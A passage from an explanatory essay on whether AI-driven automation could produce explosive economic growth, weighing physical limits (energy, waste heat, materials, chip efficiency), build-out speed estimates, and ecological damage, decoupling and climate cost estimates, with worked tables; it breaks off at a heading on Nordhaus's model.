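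In a poll of economists by the Kent Clark Center, José Scheinkman of Columbia University said that measuring AI's effect on growth will depend on better treatment of free goods and changes in quality. GDP also leaves out most of the value of living longer, though it counts the medical treatment. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give people several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than any likely change in GDP.

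Weak links are more than an accounting error. When a product becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls, the low price usually means that people place little value on having more of it. A household with unlimited computing power may still want a bigger home or more time with a doctor, and slow growth in those things limits how much better off the household becomes.

Measurement problems still affect what counts as a successful forecast. Moll's bet depends on official figures, so any gains they miss would favour the side that expects slow growth. The figures could miss a great improvement in software, advice or entertainment, but a boom in factories, robots and power stations would almost certainly show up, because firms pay for these things and statisticians can count them.

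## Energy, heat and materials as ceilings on growth

Even if machines could do every human task, the economy might still run short of energy, metal or land. Some physical limits restrict how large an economy can get, and these make little difference until it gets close to them. Others restrict how fast anyone can build the mines, factories and power stations needed for a larger economy, and these apply from the first year.

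### How large energy use can get

World energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century. *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) extends this trend at 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. The world now uses about 18 trillion watts (18 TW). Sunlight reaches Earth at about 173,000 TW, almost 10,000 times as much, so energy use would match it in about four centuries. It would match the Sun's entire output about 1,300 years from now, and the combined output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no technology could reach all those stars in time.

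Heat causes trouble sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. Murphy's formula for the surface temperature, in kelvin, is

T = ((S + q) ÷ c)^(1/4) + 33

S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 961 watts per square metre of the disc that faces the Sun, and q is the waste heat, about 0.14 in the same units. The constant c is 2.27 × 10⁻⁷, and 33 is the warming from greenhouse gases. The table applies the formula to energy growth at Murphy's rate and at 30% a year, the pace of explosive growth.

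| Point reached | Energy use compared with today | Time at 2.3% a year | Time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat has warmed the surface by 3°C | 330 times | 250 years | 22 years |
| Waste heat has warmed the surface by 10°C | 1,100 times | 305 years | 27 years |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 9,600 times | 400 years | 35 years |
| The surface reaches the boiling point of water | 15,000 times | 420 years | 37 years |
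| Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | 21 trillion times | 1,330 years | 117 years |

If energy use grew 2.3% a year, waste heat would cause dangerous warming a century or more before energy use matched the incoming sunlight, and would boil water slightly after that point. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used a similar model and found that growth of only 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Waste heat is a minor problem today, averaging 0.04 watts per square metre over Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added.

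Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear or coal power, because most of the sunlight would have warmed it anyway. But dark panels also absorb light that the ground would have reflected. If the ground reflects 30% of sunlight, a perfectly black panel that turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity adds 1.2 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear or coal plant that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity adds three. If energy use keeps growing exponentially, even cutting waste heat by nine tenths would delay the warming by only a century at Murphy's growth rate, and by less than nine years at 30% a year.

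*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the boiling point the "Kelvin Limit" and argues that using more energy for AI would only bring it closer. Murphy doesn't expect anyone to get near it. He uses the calculation to show how absurd it is to extend past growth blindly. Energy growth has already slowed over the past fifty years, and he expects growth in fossil fuels, which drove most of it, to end within decades.

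The calculation proves that energy use on Earth can double only about 13 more times, however fast it grows. This rules out infinite output if output needs energy, as well as explosive growth in energy use for longer than a few decades, but it doesn't rule out the start of explosive growth.

### From energy to output

The world uses less energy per dollar of output each year. Murphy estimates the long-run fall at 1.1% a year, using data up to about 2020. Output has grown by roughly 3% a year, but energy use by only roughly 2%.

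How much this trend raises the ceiling depends on what causes it. If energy per dollar falls by 1.1% every calendar year regardless of growth, it hardly matters during explosive growth, because output growing at 30% a year would need all of Earth's sunlight after 36 or 37 years instead of 35. But if the savings come from growth itself, as firms replace old equipment and learn better methods, the savings would speed up along with the economy. In the past, each doubling of output has needed about 60% more energy. If that pattern held, 13 doublings of energy use would support about 20 doublings of output, a millionfold increase, and output could grow by 30% a year for 52 years.

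Murphy doubts that efficiency can improve for that long. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs and can improve only threefold more before they reach the theoretical limit for white light. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement to remain in most uses.

Output could still grow if people spent more on things that need little energy, such as counselling or fine art. Murphy mainly argues that this can't continue forever. Suppose energy and material use stop growing when they support half of the economy, and total output keeps growing tenfold each century. The physical share of the economy would fall from half to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food, fuel and materials would then cost almost nothing relative to incomes, even though everyone needed them and nobody could produce more. Murphy thinks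 this is impossible, because one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. If the non-physical share could never exceed 75%, output could double only once after physical growth stopped.

The argument that physical limits cap growth is the weak-links argument with physical resources as the slow task. A fixed supply of energy therefore caps total output only if the elasticity of substitution between physical goods and everything else is below one.

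Economists usually reply that output measures value, which can rise without more energy. A new drug may save more lives than an old one and take no more energy to make. Murphy accepts that innovation and "qualitative development" could continue after growth ends. But statisticians try to adjust output for quality, so some of what he calls development already counts as growth in GDP. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as growth.

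*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) proposes that intelligent software could raise total output while energy use falls. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) argues against such hopes in general, saying that efficiency can't overcome thermodynamic limits and that digital technology does not free an economy from materials. The laws of physics set a minimum energy for smelting a tonne of iron or erasing a bit of computer memory, but not for producing a dollar of output, so deriving a ceiling on GDP also requires an assumption about what people want to buy. The record so far supports neither a fixed link between energy and output nor a complete break, since energy use per dollar of output has fallen for decades while total energy use has kept rising.

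Holden Karnofsky applies the same kind of reasoning to output. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Nobody knows how much value a given amount of matter could provide, but this would be an extraordinary amount. Even 2% growth is therefore unlikely to last as long as farming already has. Karnofsky concludes that people should take stagnation, explosion and collapse seriously as possible futures. The calculation doesn't show which is most likely, and 8,200 years leaves plenty of time for growth to fade slowly.

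### How fast an automated economy could expand

Even with free workers, a factory can't double its output overnight, because it needs more machines, and those need steel, power and other machines. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates how long doubling would take if AI and robots did all the work and technology didn't otherwise improve. Binder is a physicist by training and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

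The estimate uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The steel industry, for example, needs iron ore, coal and electricity. Binder adds the equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Each row of the table adds a complication to the ones above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with plants running day and night, allowing for maintenance | Doubling time with no stoppages |
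|---|---|---|
| Free labour and full reinvestment | 10 months | 6 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and replacing fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Even doubling every 26 months means growing 38% a year. The second row assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a computer needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a brain. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in that row's first column rises from 11 months to 18 months.

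Energy is the hardest input to expand. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. If every industry ran on electricity, Binder's 11-month doubling time would rise to about 17 months with nuclear power, or 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage is too little to get through a night, so the doubling time with reliable solar power would be longer.

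Metals limit growth less in this model. Binder expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, as companies turn to poorer ores. Iron mines would need only about 1.5 times as much. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed ten times as much equipment, the economy could still grow by 38% a year before accounting for delays and consumption. If it needed twenty times as much, growth would fall to 18%, so a severe enough shortage could prevent explosive growth.

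All these figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To match Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output today to 17%, and metals from 0.6% to about 7%. Starting from today's mix, Binder finds that energy production could double in about four years, an average of 19% a year. By that measure, growth would not be explosive at first, even after full automation. Later doublings would be faster as the new factories opened.

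Better choices among existing methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Factories without people need no offices or canteens, and cheap robot labour would make some old methods attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, and machinery would be scarce.

To estimate how much new technology could speed up growth, Binder looks at energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. Today's large solar installations take about a year, partly because their makers design them to last for decades. An economy that doubled every few months could use thin plastic panels that lasted one year. Binder estimates that such a system, with storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines, would have a payback time of about ten days. The system could double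 in a little over two weeks once the estimate includes the factories that make it and the time to build them.

That design uses types of solar cell that nobody has mass-produced, and batteries with a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The estimate covers only energy. Robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder says they could be harder to expand. The first material shortages would appear at about 100 TW, five or six times present energy use, when the panels would need more iodine and caesium than current reserves contain. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium. Covering all of Earth's land with panels would yield about 6,000 TW, or 330 times present use, a much lower ceiling than Murphy's.

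Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure for today's technology in *The Industrial Explosion*. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots in the world, which last took six years to double, could double in about a year if AI provided abundant mental labour. Like Binder, they ask what would be physically possible. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion could happen but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

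The model leaves out social and economic obstacles. Owners may not want to reinvest most of what they produce, communities may oppose the mines and power lines, and there may be too little demand for the output. Binder also assumes the hardest step, which is building robots that can do all the physical work these industries need. No robot can do this yet. Binder concludes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be correct.

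### Electricity and chips for AI

AI has to run on the existing electricity supply long before it can rebuild industry. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts data centres at 1–1.5% of world electricity use and AI at 10–20% of that, so AI's share of the total was only 0.1–0.3%. Forethought thinks this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, which would take less than seven years if AI's power use doubled every year and the total supply stayed the same. After that, AI could use much more power only if the world generated more or other customers used less.

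Local shortages could come much sooner, because data centres are concentrated in a few places and need power lines as well as power stations. Planning for them is difficult because projections of data centres' share of the growth in US electricity demand this decade range from about a quarter to three quarters. If utilities build for the higher figure and the demand doesn't appear, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. Building for the lower figure could leave new data centres waiting for a connection.

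The companies show little sign of choosing to slow down. In interviews reported in Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026), sustainability executives didn't directly say whether environmental concerns would make them reconsider growth. Microsoft's Melanie Nakagawa said the aim was to reduce "the intensity of each unit of growth". As with energy per dollar of GDP, the total can keep rising while the intensity falls.

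More efficient chips would do more computing with the same power. Forethought estimates that the most efficient chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient. The next barrier is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If each operation erases about ten bits, the maximum efficiency is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, or three million times the 2025 figure.

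If efficiency doubled every two years, present chip designs would reach their limit, a 200-fold gain, in about 15 years (between seven and eight doublings). Landauer's limit, a three-million-fold gain, would be 43 years away (between 21 and 22 doublings). Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

Electricity and chip efficiency do not closely limit how much software can improve. Forethought roughly estimates, partly from how little computing a human brain needs to learn, that better software could make AI a trillion times more efficient. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a small part of that improvement would let AI advance a long way without new power stations. Physical limits are therefore a weaker objection to rapid progress in AI than to rapid growth in factories and goods.

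### Whether the limits bind in time

Erdil and Besiroglu object that people often cite physical limits without showing that they would take effect soon enough to prevent explosive growth. By their figures, energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the energy reaching Earth from the Sun. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could expand almost a hundredfold. Even if output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, it could grow about a hundredfold, enough for 17 years of growth at 30% a year. Their energy estimate is cautious, because it starts from about twice Murphy's figure for energy use and a quarter of his figure for sunlight.

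Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century if AI can do most human work. They take shortages of land, energy and equipment more seriously. Since the spread of farming, growth has sped up about thirtyfold, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold. They settle on a lower probability after looking at the particular resources. The 40% is weak evidence because it rests on a single past case, but it allows for bottlenecks nobody has thought of.

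The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the argument that the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times today's GDP. This is almost certainly right for oil. But GDP would have to double nearly five times to reach that level, which would take 13 years at 30% annual growth. Even if no substitutes appeared, explosive growth might therefore continue for years before the shortage stopped it.

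The larger the economy must be before growth becomes explosive, the more likely it is to hit a physical limit first. With Roodman's growth exponent of 0.55, it would have to reach 66 times its present size. If energy use per dollar of output stayed the same, the economy would then use less than 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth.

In the model of full automation, B is lower, at about 0.24, so growth starting at 3% would not reach 30% until the economy was about 15,000 times its present size. At today's energy use per dollar, an economy that large would need more energy than Earth receives from sunlight. Waste heat or a lack of land would probably stop growth first. But if cheap AI workers quickly raised growth to 10%, the economy would need to grow only about 100-fold to reach 30%, which is within most of the limits. Physical ceilings therefore make explosive growth much less likely if growth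 accelerates slowly, but do little to prevent it if growth accelerates quickly.

Limits on building speed are the ones that could delay an explosion. Power stations, grids and machine factories would take years to expand even with unlimited robot labour, and costlier fuel would slow the expansion further. Sunlight, waste heat and the efficiency limits of chips mainly determine how far growth could go. At B = 0.55 and constant energy per dollar, the economy could double only about seven times between the start of explosive growth and the use of all Earth's sunlight. If it grew by 30% a year or more, those doublings would take less than 20 years, and waste heat would become dangerous sooner unless industry moved into space.

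## Climate and ecological damage as a brake on growth

Unlike the supply of sunlight, soils, fisheries and a stable climate can be damaged by a growing economy, which lowers the maximum size it can reach. The growth law g = s·y^B has no term for such damage.

The philosopher Kent Peacock argued in a 2017 chapter of *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* that Ray Kurzweil and other singularity theorists greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of biodiversity, and how much technology depends on a healthy biosphere. The same argument applies to resource exhaustion, since a society short of food, water or fuel has fewer resources to devote to inventing better computers.

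Peacock wanted work on information technology to continue, but thought nobody should count on hypothetical advances in AI to solve ecological problems that are already pressing. Peacock recommended fostering human ingenuity instead, as the one thing with a record of getting people through earlier threats to their survival. That record also supports the case for AI, since machines that supply more ingenuity might overcome the next limits, provided they arrive before the damage becomes too great.

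### A growth model in which nature runs down

Roodman tested what happens when a simulated economy depends on nature. Output Y comes from technology A, capital K, population P, skills and education H, and natural resources R:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

The model's economy reinvests part of its output in capital, people, skills and technology. In the basic version, natural resources stay fixed at 1. This holds growth back a little, because doubling capital, people and skills raises output by only 87%. But technology also improves, so output still explodes.

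Roodman then let the stock change from year to year:

yearly change in R = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

The first term represents renewal: sunlight replenishes the biosphere, so an untouched stock would double about every 700 years. The second represents depletion, with each unit of output using up 0.01 units of nature. Roodman defines natural resources broadly, including all the oil in the ground, not just proved reserves, and the wild grassland that people clear for farms.

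The table shows what the equation implies for a stock of 1 if output stays at a given level:

| Output | Renewal in the first year | Depletion in the first year | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.00004 | grows |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | stays the same |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | gone in 105 years |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | gone in 10 years |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1 | gone in 1 year |

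The simulation starts near the top row. Resources build up for centuries, and the extra supply brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. Output then shoots up, depletion overtakes renewal, and the resource stock plunges to zero, followed by output.

The fall is sudden because output declines little until the stock of nature is almost gone. With an exponent of 0.1, losing half of the stock lowers output by only 7%, and losing 99% lowers it by 37%. The economy therefore keeps using up nature at close to the full rate until none is left. Output then drops to zero, because the formula multiplies everything else by the nature term.

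Nobody measured the two numbers in the depletion equation, so the simulation can't be used to predict whether or when a real economy would collapse. It also assumes that a unit of output does the same harm however scarce nature becomes. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, since people change their behaviour and could use clean energy to purify water and store carbon. The simulation does show that when a model includes nature, growth can accelerate as it did historically without output ever becoming infinite. This answers the objection that accelerating-growth models must be wrong because they predict infinite output.

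### *The Limits to Growth* and its critics

The best-known model of this kind is World3, a computer model that linked population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two co-authors presented its results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. According to *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025), the report concluded that growth on its existing path would reach the planet's limits within 100 years and that a drastic decline would follow. It also concluded that a stable world was still possible, and more likely the sooner people worked towards it.

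In the model's standard run, mines and wells are depleted, so industry has to put more of its capital into extracting resources and has less left to replace worn-out machines. Eventually machines wear out faster than industry can replace them, and industrial output falls, followed by food production and population. If the supply of resources is doubled, growth lasts longer, but pollution ends it instead.

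Bhardwaj and colleagues use a general version of this idea. A system growing toward a fixed carrying capacity slows and levels off in an S-curve, but it can overshoot and collapse if its growth erodes that capacity. Roodman's simulation is an extreme case of overshoot, because the growth rate is still rising when the resources run out.

In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared World3's scenarios with observed data and found that two fitted best, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technical progress. In both, growth stops within a couple of decades of 2020, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in a clear collapse. In 2023 a team led by Arjuna Nebel re-estimated the model's parameters from recent data. The updated model produced a run similar to the 1972 standard run, with somewhat higher and later peaks, and it still ended in collapse.

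These checks show that World3 described fifty years of growth reasonably well. They provide much less evidence about the collapse because, as with the early part of an S-curve, the scenarios look alike until shortly before their peaks.

William Nordhaus attacked the approach in a 1973 critique of Jay Forrester's model, the predecessor of World3. He objected that the model left out technical progress, the discovery of new resources and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages miners to look for more and manufacturers to use less. Nordhaus also complained that Forrester had tested hardly any of the model's relationships against data, although its forecasts were highly sensitive to them.

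The criticism also applies to Roodman's simulation, which holds the harm per unit of output constant. The criticism is more convincing for copper than for the climate, because mine owners charge for copper ore, but factories in most of the world can still release carbon dioxide at little or no cost. Factories therefore face no rising price that would give them a reason to stop.

### How far the damage has gone

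Earth scientists track this kind of damage with nine planetary boundaries. The Potsdam Institute calls them guardrails for the systems that keep Earth stable and able to support life. Caesar and Rockström (2026), in *Planetary Health Check 2026*, published the latest annual assessment with dozens of other scientists in September. It finds that people have crossed seven of the nine. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports how serious each breach is:

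| Status in 2026 | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; loss of biodiversity and ecosystem function; nutrient flows, such as nitrogen from fertiliser; synthetic chemicals and other novel substances |
| Increasing risk | Land use; fresh water; ocean acidification |
| Within the safe range | The ozone layer; airborne particles |

Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed, and all seven breaches are the worst on record, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). Ocean acidification crossed its boundary only in 2025. Between January 2023 and September 2025, about 84% of the world's coral reef area experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, and particle levels are still unsafe in some regions, although the global average is within the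 boundary.

The number of breached boundaries supports Peacock's claim that the damage is serious and getting worse, but it doesn't measure any effect on growth. A boundary marks where the risk of large and lasting change begins to rise, and crossing it doesn't necessarily reduce output that year or even that decade. World output has kept growing at about 3% a year as the number of breaches has risen.

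That may mean the economy can tolerate a great deal of ecological damage, or that the costs come later. Forests and soils, for example, absorb part of the carbon dioxide people emit. Heat, drought and fire can reduce this absorption, and some ecosystems have begun to release carbon instead. According to the assessment, climate models may overestimate how much carbon these sinks will continue to absorb. GDP doesn't include the value of this absorption, so it could decline for years before the effects appeared in economic figures. Similarly, output in Roodman's simulation barely changes until most of the stock has gone.

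### Whether output can grow without more damage

Decoupling means that output grows faster than energy use, material use or pollution. It is called relative decoupling if these still grow and absolute decoupling if they fall.

*The Delusion of Infinite Economic Growth*, an opinion article in Scientific American, says that the world's use of materials has grown "in lockstep" with GDP since the Industrial Revolution. It cites a 2015 study by Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues, who counted the materials used to produce each country's imports as well as those extracted at home. They found no country that had deliberately achieved a lasting, economy-wide decoupling of material use from GDP between 1990 and 2008. Rich countries often look cleaner than they are because they have moved the dirtiest production abroad.

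Worldwide, the extraction of materials has grown more slowly than economic output. UN estimates put extraction at about 31 billion tonnes in 1970 and 95 billion in 2020, a threefold rise. In Roodman's series, output rose more than fivefold over almost the same period. This is relative decoupling, meaning that extraction per unit of output fell even though total extraction rose.

The figures for carbon dioxide are similar. Emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose roughly 60% between 1990 and 2019, from about 23 billion tonnes to about 37 billion, while output grew 2.7-fold. Some countries have done much better. Britain has roughly halved the emissions produced on its territory since 1990, while its economy has grown by well over half. So absolute decoupling of carbon emissions is possible, at least in a rich country with modest growth.

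Explosive growth would require far faster improvement. From 1990 to 2019, world emissions per dollar of output fell by about 1.8% a year. The table shows how fast they would have to fall at different growth rates:

| Growth of output per year | Fall in emissions per dollar needed to keep emissions level | Fall needed to halve emissions in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% a year | 9% a year |
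| 10% | 9% a year | 15% a year |
| 30% | 23% a year | 28% a year |

Even at ordinary growth rates, the world did not cut emissions per unit of output fast enough over three decades to hold total emissions steady. If the economy grew 30% a year, holding them steady would require cutting emissions per unit of output about thirteen times as fast as the world did in that period.

Improving efficiency also saves less energy than engineers might expect, because people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose energy is the whole cost of a service such as heating, and a new device halves the energy needed and so the cost. If the elasticity of demand is 0.3, people use 23% more of the service, so energy use falls by 38% instead of 50%. At an elasticity of one, energy use doesn't fall at all, and above one it rises.

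A 2021 review led by the energy researcher Paul Brockway concluded that rebound across the whole economy may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency gain. Growth at AI companies has outweighed large gains in chip efficiency, whether or not those gains caused the growth. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that, over the same years, Google's emissions rose by nearly 50% (2019 to 2023), Microsoft's by 29% (2020 to 2023) and Meta's by 66% (2021 to 2023).

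### What warming costs the economy

Estimates of how much climate change will reduce output vary widely. The latest version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model, published with Lint Barrage, puts the loss from 3°C of warming at about 3% of world output. In 2015 Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared hot and cool years in many countries and estimated that unchecked warming would leave average income in 2100 about 23% lower than it would otherwise be.

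A third estimate, which newspapers reported widely, comes from a paper that Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues retracted in December 2025. They had calculated in *Nature* in April 2024 that climate change would cut world income by 19% within about 26 years. Other researchers then found that anomalous data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Without that country, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Kotz and colleagues' revised analysis gave a loss of 17% by mid-century, with more uncertainty than before, but this figure deserves less trust than an ordinary published result because it comes from a revision of a retracted paper.

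Much of the disagreement is about whether a hot year lowers output once or slows growth permanently. If warming made the economy 3% smaller and then left its growth alone, the loss would stay at 3%. If warming lowered growth from 3% to 2.5% a year, output after 75 years would be about 31% smaller than without warming. The historical data don't clearly separate these two effects, because the effect of one hot year is small compared with everything else that moves GDP.

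One way to judge the size of these losses is to ask how long the economy would take to grow by the same amount:

| Estimate | Loss of output | Status | Growth lost at 3% a year | Growth lost at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Barrage, 3°C of warming | 3% | not retracted | 1 year | 6 weeks |
| Kotz and colleagues, mid-century | 17% | revision of a retracted paper | 6 years | 9 months |
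| Burke and colleagues, 2100 | 23% | not retracted | 9 years | 1 year |

None of these losses would prevent explosive growth once it had begun, but they matter more to a hyperbolic forecast that starts from today's growth rate. Spread over 26 years, a 17% loss would reduce annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points, from 3% to 2.3%. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the projected time until output becomes infinite would then rise from 61 years to about 79. The same loss could have almost no effect on a forecast based on cheap AI workers.

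But all three estimates describe warming caused by an economy that grows at ordinary rates. The statistical ones also rely on past weather, which can't show what happens after an ice sheet collapses or several harvests fail together. So all three are a poor guide to the damage from a much larger economy that still burns fossil fuels.

### Whether growth would do harm, and whether harm would stop growth

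O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within ecological limits instead of higher GDP. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that if AI produces explosive growth, the result "could be catastrophic for the environment". AI might make each factory more efficient, but people would produce and consume much more, which would probably outweigh the savings.

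They support this with research on decoupling and rebound but do not simulate it. With Roodman's exponent, growth reaches 30% a year when the economy is 66 times its present size. Between 1990 and 2019, each doubling of output came with about 40% more carbon dioxide emissions. As a rough calculation, if that pattern continued, emissions would be about 7.5 times as high as now, or 280 billion tonnes a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a central estimate of about 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The world would then warm by about 1.3°C per decade, roughly as much as it has since the late nineteenth century.

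An economy that size would almost certainly not use today's mix of fuels, so this calculation shows what would happen without much faster decoupling. It supports the warning from O'Neill and colleagues and reveals a gap in the more optimistic research. O'Neill and colleagues cite a review in which over 80% of studies describe AI's effect on the environment as positive, but most of those studies cover how AI could solve a particular environmental problem and leave out the effects of a larger economy.

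O'Neill and colleagues warn about what explosive growth would do to the environment, which assumes that the growth happens, whereas Peacock argues that ecological damage could keep technology from getting that far. Someone can accept the warning and still expect explosive growth. Worse expected damage gives more reason to fear that growth, but doesn't by itself make it less likely.

For damage to prevent the explosion, it would have to hit something the economy can't do without, and do so early enough. Food is the obvious candidate. Farming accounts for only about 4% of world output, so a simple sum suggests that losing half of it would cost 2%. The weak-links formula gives a larger answer because other goods are poor substitutes for food:

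| Fall in farm output | Simple sum | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 26% | 78% |

A severe enough farming failure could therefore wreck an economy in which farming had seemed unimportant. Published damage estimates imply farm output losses far below 90%, but they are least reliable for this kind of disaster.

Timing makes it harder for environmental damage to prevent a growth explosion. At 30% a year, output would grow almost 14-fold in ten years. Much of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide appears within about a decade, but ice sheets take centuries to melt and ecosystems can decline slowly, so much of the harm from an explosion would arrive after it was well under way. Peacock's argument is more plausible in another form, in which damage from ordinary growth could slow research before AI reaches the level needed for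 an explosion. Current damage estimates suggest this would more likely delay an explosion by years than prevent it permanently.

Governments could also stop the growth before ecological damage did. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, which would limit rebound directly. If countries enforced strict caps and technology couldn't get round them, growth would slow. The ecological evidence is a reason to adopt such caps, but it isn't enough to predict whether countries will.

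### Whether technology could loosen the limits

People who expect explosive growth can reply that cleaner energy, new materials and better research could reduce the damage per unit of output, which Roodman sets at 0.01 units. If this rate fell fast enough, the simulated stock of resources would recover and the explosive growth would continue.

Forecasts of resource exhaustion can fail, as one did for oil. The blogger kmoptimal, in *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony*, recalls once thinking that fuel shortages ruled out Kurzweil's forecast. The "peak oil" movement had predicted that production would soon peak and then fall. Conventional production has not exceeded its 2005–06 high, but fracking and horizontal drilling then opened up so much other oil that total production kept rising.

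*Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2019) offers a theory of why this happens. In its model, firms add to their usable reserves by inventing ways to extract poorer deposits. Each new method is harder to develop than the last, but poorer deposits contain much more material, and the two effects cancel out. Output and extraction can then grow together at a steady rate while resource prices stay flat, as the prices of many minerals roughly have over the long run.

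Costs eventually rise if poorer deposits are not large enough to make up for being harder to mine. Explosive growth also depletes resources much faster than steady growth. In the *Scientific American* article's example, a supply of lithium lasts 30 years if demand grows by 10% a year. Four times as much lithium would last only 44 years, because the extra supply covers just two more doublings of demand. If demand grew by 30% a year, quadrupling the supply would add about five years.

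The same article also shows how a real limit can lead to a wrong forecast. It predicted that the exponential rise in computing power would end by about 2025 because engineers couldn't make transistors much smaller. Transistors do have a minimum size, but engineers have kept finding other ways to get more computing for the same money.

Fracking, however, relieved a shortage by making more fossil fuel available to burn. Innovation that eases a resource shortage can worsen pollution, and markets reward easing shortages far more reliably than reducing pollution. The response to ozone depletion is a better precedent for controlling pollution. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying ozone, and manufacturers developed substitutes. But those chemicals were used in a small group of products, while carbon dioxide comes from most of the world's energy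 supply.

The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, making it possible to expand power supplies without burning more fuel. Rapid growth could speed up the shift to clean energy. If a twentieth of all equipment wears out each year, about a third of the equipment in use is less than five years old at 3% growth, compared with nearly four fifths at 30% growth. A fast-growing economy would therefore switch to clean technology much sooner if its new equipment is clean, but would commit itself to far more pollution if that equipment is dirty. Solar power also would not remove the demand for metals and land or bring back extinct species.

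AI-aided research is the least proven part of the reply. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that AI's expansion will have no moderate outcome and will either speed up the breach of critical limits, partly through its own waste heat, or become the most effective single tool for controlling the other pressures. But AI could easily do some of both, by helping chemists design better batteries while its data centres raise demand for gas. AI is far more capable than when Peacock called such help hypothetical, and it may yet produce the cleaner technologies its supporters expect. So far, pressure has kept rising on all seven of the boundaries already crossed, and any help from AI has been too small to stop it.

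## What current economic figures show

If machines were about to set off a growth explosion, some effects should appear in ordinary statistics before output grew by 30% a year. In a 2015 paper, published in an academic journal in 2021, Nordhaus worked out which figures should change, so that economists could keep "a running scoreboard" on the question. Researchers at Stanford University now keep one.

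### Nordhaus's model

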